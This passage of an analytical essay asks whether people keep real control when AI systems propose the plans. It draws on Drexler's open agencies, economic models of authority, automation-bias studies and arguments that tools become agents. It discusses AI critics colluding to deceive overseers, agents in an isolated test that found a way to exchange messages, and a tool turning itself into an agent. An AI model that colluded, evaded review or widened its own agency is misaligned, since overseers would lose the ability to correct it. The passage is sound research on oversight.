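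Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. Shah agreed that much depends on how well tasks divide. Ngo doubted that they divide well, and gave writing his own comments as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to split that between an understanding service and an essay-writing service.

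### "Absent high confidence"

The fifth premise depends on a condition that may not last. A leader who hands a decision to an AI system gains some benefit b, such as time saved or a better choice, but accepts some probability p that the system will choose badly and against her wishes, causing a loss L. As a rough rule, handing over the decision is worthwhile when b is greater than p × L. If b is 1 and L is 1,000, p has to be below one in a thousand. For a higher-level decision, b might be 0.1 and L 10,000, and then p has to be below one in 100,000. This is Drexler's point about rising risks and declining benefits, and it explains why people would hand over the highest decisions last, but not why they would never hand them over.

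A leader benefits greatly from handing over a decision if she often overrules her adviser and does worse as a result. If she nearly always takes the adviser's first recommendation, she saves only some time. Drexler's premise that the benefit is slight therefore holds best for a leader who rarely overrules the adviser, and she is the chief executive whom Ngo would dismiss.

Leaders will also act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Years of good decisions on small matters will make an AI system seem trustworthy, whether or not they are good evidence of how it would handle a rare and enormous one. In a competitive industry, the company that trusts AI most will hand over its strategic decisions first. If failures are rare, it will probably do well for a long time, and its competitors will conclude that they should hand over theirs too.

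Some researchers already plan for a deliberate handover to AI systems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, people can at first make up for the AI systems' weaknesses, for instance if the systems are safe to defer to on everything except making good strategic choices. The systems can also ask people for advice, though this might eventually be too slow or uncompetitive. The paper also warns that the systems' main task, making further deference go well, is open-ended and that people can't check the output effectively. People would therefore need some other reason to trust it.

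Trust plays a different role in Drexler's more recent writing. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he says that people don't have to trust entities smarter than themselves. He explains in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that an organisation can produce trustworthy results through the way it divides up proposing, choosing, acting and monitoring, even if no single component is reliable. AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise each other's, and people choose among the plans with AI advice, an arrangement that he says justifies more trust while requiring less.

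Leaders who trust the whole arrangement have less reason to stay in it, which may seem to undermine the fifth premise. Drexler could reply that the arrangement they trust includes people making the choices, and that leaders would need separate reasons to trust an arrangement without them. This is a fairly good answer, but its strength depends on whether the people catch mistakes that the AI critics miss. If they don't, removing them makes the arrangement no less reliable.

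Drexler also describes the later essay as conditional analysis and strategic preparation, not prediction. In 2019 he wrote that we can expect leaders to keep their authority, whereas the later essay treats human choice as part of a design he recommends. This position is easier to defend, but it gives less reassurance about what will happen if nobody adopts the design.

*Keep The Future Human*, a proposal for AI that remains a controllable tool, likewise requires that systems be designed so that people don't delegate key decisions. To the extent that a system does act on its own, its developers should provide a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. A leader would need such a number to apply the rule above. If the probability were low enough, under that rule she would hand the decision over, and anyone who still wanted a person to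 make it would need a reason other than the risk of a bad choice.

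## Whether choosing among AI-prepared options is real control

Suppose an AI system drafts three plans for a hospital and recommends one, and the chief executive signs it after reading for twenty minutes. If she would have signed whichever plan the system recommended, the system made the decision, even though she had the right to make it.

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board they hardly control. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever the divisions send them. At each level the superior could overrule the people below, but she holds back when they know much more than she does and want roughly the same things.

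### A superior who knows less than her staff

In the model, a principal hires an agent to find a project. There are at least three candidates, which all look alike at first, and each party would lose heavily from at least one of them. A party who has learned nothing about them would therefore rather do no project than pick one at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent may have a different favourite, because some projects bring him private benefits such as better career prospects or less work.

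Four more quantities matter:

- E is the probability that the principal learns what every project is worth.
- e is the probability that the agent does.
- α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average.
- g(E) is what it costs the principal to look into the projects. It rises more and more steeply as E approaches 1.

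In the simplest version, only one project benefits the principal and only one benefits the agent, and α is the probability that they are the same project.

A principal who has learned the values picks her own favourite. If she hasn't learned them and the agent has, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and she can't find anything better. So the agent effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. If the agent nearly always knows the projects, with e = 0.95, and E is 0.9, he decides in 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. If E falls to 0.1, he decides in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases, even though the principal's formal powers haven't changed.

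Approving the agent's proposal without understanding it is quite rational here. The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose, and the second covers those where she relies on the agent. She gets B if she learns the values and eαB on average if she doesn't, so learning them is worth only the difference, (1 − eα)B. She keeps looking until the effort of becoming a little more certain outweighs that gain.

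### Better agents give people less reason to look

The value of the principal's own information falls as the agent becomes better informed or better aligned with her, because αe rises. For example, suppose B is 1 and the marginal cost of looking is 0.1 × E/(1 − E), which starts at zero and grows without limit as E approaches 1. The principal's best choice is then E = x/(x + 0.1), where x is 1 − αe. The three agents below are invented.

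| Agent | e | α | Value of looking (1 − αe) | Principal's E | How often the agent decides | Principal's payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 6% | 0.91 |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.59 | 39% | 0.94 |
| Excellent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.98 |

The principal does better as her control decreases. If she has judged the agent correctly, she has little reason to object, because he makes most of the decisions and makes them nearly as she would.

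But suppose she mistakes an agent whose α is 0.5 for the excellent one. She still looks into only 17% of decisions, and her average payoff drops to 0.58. If she had known his α, she would have looked into 83% of them and received 0.92. She is also slow to discover the mistake, because she looks into so few decisions.

AI systems differ from employees in ways that affect this result. A superior who often overrules her staff discourages them from working out proposals, because they expect her to replace them. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a major reason not to interfere. In their model, a well-run firm gives managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, so that the subordinates can expect their proposals to be accepted fairly often. Being overruled doesn't make an AI system search less thoroughly, unless its developers trained it to respond that way. Someone who directs AI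 systems can therefore overrule them as often as she likes without making their work worse, which is a point in favour of human control.

The superior has to divide her attention among all her subordinates, so the more agents she oversees, the harder it is to look closely at any one of them. In the model, she would take on infinitely many subordinates if each came without a fixed cost. Copies of an AI service are cheap, so an organisation has good reason to keep adding them, and the same few people have to watch them all.

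In the model, the agent gains from telling the principal more only if β is greater than e. Here β is the share of his private benefit that he would still receive if she chose her own favourite project, and e is the probability that he knows the projects. An agent who almost always knows them has an e close to 1, so he prefers to keep her uninformed unless their interests nearly coincide. An AI adviser needn't have private interests, but the company that sells it may earn more from some recommendations than from others.

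A principal who knows little can still insist on evidence. In the model, information is "hard" if she can check it immediately and without effort, and "soft" if she has to take it on trust. If one of the serious candidates would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her hard information that rules it out. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* expects AI to supply such information for software by writing programs with mathematical proofs that a checker either accepts or rejects. These proofs show that a program meets its specification, but hardly anything comparable exists for a plan to reorganise a hospital.

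A superior can also choose to overrule subordinates only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she understands the smaller decisions and lets them pass anyway. An outsider would have trouble telling the two apart, even by counting how often she overrules people, since subordinates who expect a refusal won't make the proposal. Shah gave his habit of following Google Maps almost every time as an example of staying involved, but it could be either selective overruling or rubber-stamping.

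### What reviewers miss

The principal in the model at least knows whether she has understood the projects, but real reviewers often think they have understood something when they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

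Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount whatever contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make experts give up correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did.

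The seven per cent figure understates how often the experts were misled when the AI was wrong, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Of the judgments that the AI changed, more got worse than got better. With a more accurate AI, more would presumably improve than get worse, and the experts would then have even more reason to go along with it.

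Two factors in the economists' model, the effort of looking and the principal's opinion of her agent, also mattered in a much larger experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI.

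*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. A minister who knows her field and must answer for the result may therefore be a better reviewer than most experimental subjects. But the studies also differed in many other ways, and the pathology experts were working in their own field.

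### Reviewing an agent's plan and its record

Checking one estimate is much easier than checking a long piece of work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent operates a web browser. The user can edit the agent's plan in advance, take over the browser, approve important actions and read a running record of what the agent has done.

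In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm used the system for several tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a collection of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a record that listed three items as added to the cart, when the cart contained only two. The economists would class that record as soft information, although it probably looked like proof to the participant.

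The researchers then tried out different summaries of the agent's work on another twelve people. A flowchart of the process led to the fewest errors found, and a list of the task's requirements the most. They built a new interface around the requirements and the agent's assumptions and tested it on twelve participants. Effects were measured with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

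- Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65 for time).
- Their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18).
- When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

These figures are rough because they come from only twelve people. Still, an interface that makes reviewers faster and more confident but no more accurate could easily be mistaken for a success. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

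Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help. Explanations can even make overreliance worse, because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, according to earlier research cited in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Ghosh's team instead tested "cognitive forcing functions", questions that users must answer before they can continue. In the experiment, 214 participants each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had put a wrong step in one plan, left a step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third.

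One group of participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a control group answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Combining the two sets appeared to be ineffective or even harmful. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so an organisation that chose its review tools by user satisfaction would probably have chosen the wrong one.

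In both sets of experiments, showing the AI's assumptions helped, probably because reviewers can compare them with what they want, which they know better than the AI does. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. For this reason, they expect human review to stay important even as models improve. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes, but they would still need to find out what the user wants now.

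These studies make human review look poor, but they mostly tested a person working alone with a single output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs, and that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do. It concludes that oversight has to take place while the agent is working. Drexler had already proposed a way of organising the work that includes such oversight and gives the reviewer rival plans and AI critics.

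### Open agencies and role architectures

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* contrasts this arrangement, in which people choose among plans that AI models propose, with a single agent whose goals and plans are hidden. Plans in an open agency have to be written in a form that other systems can follow, and people can usually read them too. Most proposals are rejected, and a poorly explained plan is likely to be one of them, so a model gains nothing by being obscure.

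Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, not the systems that fill them. The work can be divided without limiting what each system is able to do, and a very capable model could fill any of these roles. His emphasis has changed since he started writing, when AI systems were separate and narrow.

*Role Architectures* works out the practical side, assuming models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make a serious mistake. To guard against those mistakes, it limits how much depends on any single proposal, evaluation or action. The model also starts each task from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier tasks, and stops when the task is done. Even planning for the next fifty years can be a short task, because proposing a long-term plan doesn't take long. Extra roles are easy to add, since a new one may need only a new prompt, and cross-checking uses computing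 time instead of paid staff.

*Role Architectures* says that in this design "choice is a human function", and AI systems support it by evaluating and explaining the options. Drexler now calls the general pattern "agency architectures". *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares it to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything. Results inform later choices of both goals and methods.

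The design would give the economists' principal rival proposals, so she would no longer depend on one agent's favourite. A critic could show her the page on which the budget doesn't add up, which is close to hard information. Aghion and Tirole discuss an arrangement in which an agent may start work without approval and the principal can stop it later at some loss, so she intervenes only when the damage from continuing would be greater. Carrying out the plan in small steps would reduce the loss from stopping, so more mistakes would be worth stopping.

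But a good open agency also produces better plans that suit her better, which raises αe and gives her less reason to look closely, just as a single excellent agent would. The design makes each hour of her attention more productive, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to spend the hour.

### One decision, step by step

Imagine the mayor of a small town whose river floods every few years. An open agency might handle the problem like this:

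1. The mayor sets the goal. She wants the old town protected for fifty years, at a cost of at most 40 million, without moving the primary school.
2. Four models propose plans: a flood wall, new wetlands upstream, buying out the lowest streets, and a system of pumps.
3. Other models look for faults. One works out that the wall would send the water into the next village. Another points out that the town doesn't own the land for the wetlands.
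4. The mayor and her council compare the plans. They notice that all four would close the riverside market, and they ask for a new set that keeps it. From the second set they choose smaller wetlands with a low wall.
5. One system gets three weeks and a fixed budget to survey the soil. It has no authority to buy land or hire builders.
6. A separate monitoring system reports that the soil holds less water than the plan assumed. The plan goes back to the council before anyone has started to dig.

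The mayor has real control here, and she exercises most of it by sending back the first set of plans. If she had simply picked the best of the four, the town would have lost its market without anyone deciding that it should. She noticed because she shops there. The models might have flagged the market for her if they predicted that she would care, but a national health plan would have thousands of such details, and no minister would know them all from personal experience.

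She may also have lost some control without knowing it. Somebody or something decided how bad a flood the plans had to withstand and which costs the comparison included, and may have dropped a fifth plan before she saw the list. In the experiments on reviewing plans, questions about assumptions helped people with this sort of problem, so it would make sense to include them in step 4.

A commenter on Drexler's essay raised a related objection, that choosing among proposals reveals little about what the chooser wants. Even someone who could read four billion proposals and pick the best would reveal only 32 bits about her preferences, because 32 yes-or-no answers can single out one item among about four billion. A proposal for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. The mayor, choosing from four plans, reveals two bits. The commenter suggested giving the models feedback over many rounds,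 since each comparison between two proposals adds another bit.

The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its importance, since a decision to go to war may take only one. But the objection does show that nearly everything in the chosen plan comes from the goal the mayor set, the models' inferences about her, and the models' own tendencies, rather than from her choice. When she wrote back about the market, she gave information she couldn't have expressed by choosing among the four plans. An open agency therefore gives people much more control if it lets them reply in words and ask for revised plans than if it only offers a menu.

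### Could the critics work together?

All this assumes that the critics do criticise, but a common worry is that very capable AI systems would see a shared interest in deceiving people and cover for one another. Drexler replied in section 20 of the 2019 report that such collusion is fragile. He listed conditions that make it easier and conditions that disrupt it, and argued that a sensible design produces the disruptive ones anyway.

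| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Why designers would choose the harder conditions anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Several competing systems propose better answers than one |
| A plot that survives some defectors | A plot that a single defector ruins | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Participants with similar histories and aims | Diverse participants, some with opposed aims | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
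| Repeated dealings that everyone can observe | One-off decisions, mostly out of sight of the others | Fixed systems without memory handle each problem afresh |
| Shared knowledge of the whole situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system gets the information that its task requires |

He also considers a worst case, in which a superintelligent system deduces from almost no evidence that others like it exist. He says it would also deduce that systems unlike it exist, including hostile judges, and would conclude that deception is too risky.

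The argument is persuasive for truly diverse systems but applies less well to the cheapest way of building an open agency. *Role Architectures* allows a single model to fill all the roles under different prompts. The critic and proposer then have opposite jobs but the same training, and Drexler lists similarity among the conditions for collusion. He also admits that some tasks need memory that lasts between episodes, which brings back repeated dealings. He proposes storing this information in a form that people can audit, but acknowledges that this may be difficult. Isolation can also fail in practice, as it did in July 2026 when AI agents in a supposedly isolated test found a way to exchange messages.

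Critics with the same training could also miss the same things without colluding. Suppose each of three critics has a 70% chance of catching a certain flaw. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the critics are identical, they all miss it 30% of the time, as often as one critic would. Copies of one model with different prompts will be somewhere in between. The mayor sees three favourable reports in either case, and she will probably be more reassured than she should be.

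So whoever runs an open agency has to pay for diversity, perhaps by buying critics from competing developers. The benefit is hard to see because it consists of avoided mistakes. One could measure it by planting known flaws in some plans, as Ghosh's team did with its writing tasks, and counting how many flaws the critics catch as a group.

### Well-behaved parts and a drifting whole

Even honest and diverse components might add up to a system that nobody wants. Another commenter on Drexler's essay argued that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every part is ethical, citing misaligned corporations made up of good people. The commenter also doubted that an open agency's goals would be easy to change, since corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also have many parts and their goals can be notoriously hard to change.

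Drexler argues that planning models respond to goals as prompts, so they have no goal of their own to defend. That seems right about the planner, since the mayor gets new plans when she types a new goal. But after ten years of flood protection, the town also has contracts, staff, sensors, and a dozen AI services whose budgets depend on the programme, and a new prompt doesn't change any of those.

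Drexler had described something similar in 2019. In section 19 of the report, he wrote that a whole system of services can tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, even though no part of it is planning to do so. Useful software stays in use, and services that compete well attract resources. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the biologists' word for movements like a plant's growth toward light. He says that treating them as the will of a single agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy.

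His point about will addresses the fear of a scheming superintelligence, but it doesn't do much to keep the mayor in control. Suppose the town renews its contract with whichever survey service finds the most problems, because surveys are meant to find problems. The planners respond sensibly to each new problem, the critics check each response, and the council approves each step because it is within budget. Every component does its job and the mayor approves all of it, yet flood protection ends up taking a third of the town's spending, a share that nobody proposed and the council never voted on.

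Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, explain more exactly why checking the steps isn't enough. They call the set of actions an AI agent may take without asking its "delegation envelope". An action is inside the envelope if it fits what the task means, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. In their example, an agent may rearrange an employee's domestic trip in the same cabin class as long as the fare rises by less than a fixed amount. Close to that limit it has to ask, and beyond it the agent needs approval. The more serious the action, the more certain the agent has to be that all four conditions hold.

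A series of steps can be forbidden even though each step is inside the envelope. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore require every action to be inside its own envelope and the whole sequence to meet a further condition, G, which covers things like the order of the steps, the separation of duties and the total risk. Their framework is conceptual, and they haven't yet tested it on a working system.

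In the mayor's town, G could be a rule that flood protection may not take more than a tenth of the budget without a full council vote. That would have caught the drift, and it would have let the council pass most of the small steps and concentrate on the few that came near the limit. This is a workable way to overrule only in important matters, but somebody has to think of the rule before the drift happens. And as Armesto and Kolb point out, an action that a policy authorises is only as good as the policy. A council that never revisits its rules will eventually be governed by the priorities of its former members.

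One reader defended the open agency by arguing that every deceptive answer leaves a record and that people will stop using a model once they catch it lying. This gives developers a strong reason to make honest components, but it doesn't help against drift in which no component lies.

The same discussion under Drexler's essay raised a more basic doubt about the human role. A commenter worried that an open agency would be too slow to deal with hostile AI if people made the choices. The reader who defended the design replied that an AI model could evaluate a plan by judging whether it met the users' preferences. The commenter had assumed that humans would be consulted on each decision, and then dropped the objection.

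*Role Architectures* makes clear that Drexler wants people to choose. But the defender was right that the design would also work without them. A model that predicts the mayor's preferences could take over step 4, and the proposers, critics and monitors would work as before. The model might even have had information about the market. The mayor would then not learn of the plan until the digging started, and the town would get roughly what she was expected to want for as long as the predictions were good.

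## The economic pressure to automate integration

If waiting for the mayor delayed the flood works too long, her town would have a practical reason to let software choose the plan. Companies face more of this pressure because they compete on speed, which towns rarely do. A builder that takes a week to approve its own plans may lose the contract to one that takes an hour.

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of pressure will favour agent AIs, which act without people. A tool AI only supplies information, such as a prediction or a plan, and people approve and carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate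 finding the best action from carrying it out, so even very capable AI could remain a tool. Gwern replies that agents will beat tools at both acting and learning.

### What it costs to wait for a person

The argument about acting relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take a growing share of the time and eventually limit the overall speed. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so better software can at most double the speed at which the firm trades.

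Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and 10 of them need a person. Even if machines did the other 90 in no time, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speed-up is at most tenfold. If only 1 hour needs a person, it is at most a hundredfold. More generally, if h hours need a person and machines do the rest s times as fast as a person would, the project takes h + (100 − h)/s hours.

| Speed of the machines | 10 hours need a person | 1 hour needs a person | No hours need a person |
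|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 19 hours | 10.9 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 hours | 1.1 hours | 6 minutes |

If the machines work at ten times human speed, removing the person cuts the project from 19 hours to 10. At a thousand times, it cuts the project from about ten hours to six minutes. The person works the same ten hours in both cases, but keeping her makes the project take about twice as long in the first case and about a hundred times as long in the second. Gwern concludes that a company may eventually replace her with an AI system that is worse in many respects, as long as it is cheaper or faster where that matters.

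Suppose the person spends nine of those ten hours passing files between services and making their results fit together, and one hour deciding what she wants. Automating the nine hours raises the limit on the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. They are also easier to give up than the last hour, because she still sets the goal. The economic pressure is therefore to automate integration first. Whether the company then automates the last hour depends on how much a further speed-up is worth.

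Saving the time a person takes to decide is often worth little, because something else is slow. Concrete takes weeks to harden, and if a drug trial takes two years to show whether patients recover, saving a day of deliberation hardly matters. A person also causes no delay if the work can continue while she thinks, as in Drexler's proposal that people guide AI research from outside the loop. The pressure to automate is strongest where machines do everything else quickly, as in trading, online advertising and some kinds of warfare. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the workload was leading the overseers to approve decisions without really checking them.

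The essay also argues that people want results more than advice. A traveller uses directions only to reach her destination, so she will prefer a car that drives her there. That is a good reason to expect self-driving cars, but she still has to tell the car where to go.

### Do agents learn better?

Gwern considers the argument about learning more important. A system that can choose will learn and reason better than one that can't, because much of thinking consists of choices. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A system can also choose which examples to train on, and it can search for better designs for the next network.

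Choosing one's own examples can save a lot of work. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a seal fails. She needs seven tests if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, but something like a hundred if she picks temperatures at random. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from a fixed set of games, then became better than any human by playing against itself.

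The best possible agent must also be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. This proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. It also compares the best possible systems, while a company has to choose among systems it can afford, and Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

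Large language models count partly against both sides. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool learns, so a system evidently doesn't have to act in the world to become widely capable. Yet Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model with only this training, could imitate agents. Developers can therefore train a model as a tool and later turn it into an agent.

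Most of the choices in Gwern's argument are compatible with the services model. Drexler expected automated searches for better network designs, and the services he describes consult one another. Choosing which data to look up, or which service to call, is part of integration. If Gwern is right, machines that make these choices will do better than machines that wait for a person to decide, but it doesn't follow that they should also choose the purpose of the work.

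Even so, the person using a system may not be the one who sets its goal. A footnote in the essay returns to the example of Google Maps. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users and adjusts the service to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, which changes how the roads fill up, and Google learns from the result. Gwern suggests that the whole system is an agent with a hidden goal, although each driver sees only a tool. Google is the principal for everything except the driver's choice of destination.

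### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes a much shorter argument in a post called *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it.

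For example, a warehouse manager asks a planning tool for the cheapest way to keep the shelves full. The tool compares hiring another buyer, changing suppliers and placing the orders itself. The last option ranks first because it costs almost nothing and works at night. The tool only has to search widely enough to include itself among the options; it doesn't have to want anything, despite the post's title.

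Armstrong adds that this might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be complicated and create an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to keep consulting the tool and always follow its advice. In the second case, the warehouse manager would still click "approve" on every order.

One reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create a lasting agent, because an agent that never stops would violate the instruction. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, and the plan it suggests can still contain an agent. He agreed that his example was a toy and that the real question was how far it applied to actual systems.

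The argument is weaker if the manager reads the plan and knows what she is accepting. If she gives the tool a budget and a list of approved suppliers, she has appointed an orchestrator with bounded powers, which the services model allows. Another reader of the post described a route that is probably more common, asking how anyone would keep people from making a tool more agent-like when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. For example, the manager might let the tool reorder packing tape this month and find it negotiating with suppliers a year later, though she doesn't remember deciding to allow that.

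### When human checks pay for themselves

Both arguments assume that agents can do the work. If they often fail, a person who catches mistakes early saves more than she costs, so the economic pressure favours keeping her. How much she saves depends mostly on the agent's time horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these failures using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then works like a half-life. An agent with a horizon of T hours completes a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/T), so doubling the length of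 the task squares the chance of success. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

An agent with a 5-hour horizon succeeds at a 20-hour task with probability 2^(−4), or one time in sixteen. If nobody checks the work until the end and the agent starts over after every failure, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 320 agent-hours.

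Now suppose a person checks the work every 5 hours, catches every mistake, and has the agent redo only the last stretch when it contains one. Each stretch succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average, or 10 agent-hours. The four stretches together take 40 agent-hours, 280 fewer than without her checks.

With a horizon of 80 hours, the agent completes the whole task 84% of the time. It needs about 24 agent-hours without interim checks and about 21 with them, so the same checks now save only three.

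Interim checks also change the number of reviews, since somebody has to look at each finished attempt even without them. At the 5-hour horizon, a person reviews 16 complete attempts without interim checks, or 8 short stretches with them. At the 80-hour horizon, she reviews about 1.2 complete attempts without interim checks, or 4.2 stretches with them. Short stretches take less time to read, but for each review someone has to find her, interrupt her and remind her what the project is about. If she takes two hours to respond, the interim checks at the 80-hour horizon add about six hours of waiting to save three hours of work that the machine may finish in minutes.

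An AI system could also do the checking. The calculation assumes a reviewer, human or not, that catches every mistake, and no reviewer does. Suppose the reviewer misses one faulty stretch in ten and never rejects a good one. At the 5-hour horizon, about 91% of the stretches that pass are sound, so all four are sound in only 68% of finished tasks. At the 80-hour horizon, all four are sound in 98% of finished tasks. A company with unreliable agents therefore has good reason to pay for the best reviewer it can find, who may well be human. If its agents are reliable, a cheap automatic reviewer that misses the same share of faulty stretches does little harm on average.

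### If the failure rate changes

Ord's proposal that the failure rate is constant has been disputed since he made it. He withdrew it in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a more flexible curve with a parameter k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and the estimate for people was about 0.37, so both seemed to become more reliable the further they got into a task.

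But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this kind of data can't support the conclusion. If an agent has a constant high failure rate on some tasks and a constant low one on others, nearly all its successes on long tasks will come from the second group. Its overall success rate will therefore level off as tasks get longer. This makes the agent look as if it becomes more reliable during a task, even though its failure rate within each task never changes.

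Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising rate. These results rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as the independence of separate runs. In the newer release, the sign of a rising rate disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

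Other experiments give the constant rate some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared curves for 36 combinations of models and tasks, and a constant chance of failure at each step fitted best in 28 of them. In the others, a strong model could be nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fail abruptly. A company that knew that length would want to divide the work into slightly shorter tasks.

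The dispute matters a great deal for agents with short horizons but very little for those with long ones. The table gives the agent-hours for the 20-hour task, with each checked stretch counted as a new task. The value 1.5 only illustrates a rising rate.

| Failure rate | 5-hour horizon, no interim checks | 5-hour horizon, checks | 80-hour horizon, no interim checks | 80-hour horizon, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
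| Falling (k = 0.6) | 98 | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 320 | 40 | 24 | 21 |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 5,120 | 40 | 22 | 20 |

In every row, the checks save a lot of machine time at the short horizon but only two to four hours at the long one. Longer horizons will therefore probably remove this reason for human checkpoints, although nobody knows the shape of the curve.

### Mistakes that cost more than machine time

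The analysis so far assumes that a failed task wastes only the hours spent on it. That is roughly true of a draft report, which a company can throw away, but an agent that pays suppliers or changes patients' prescriptions can do harm that running the task again won't undo. At the 80-hour horizon, the agent still fails at 16% of its 20-hour tasks.

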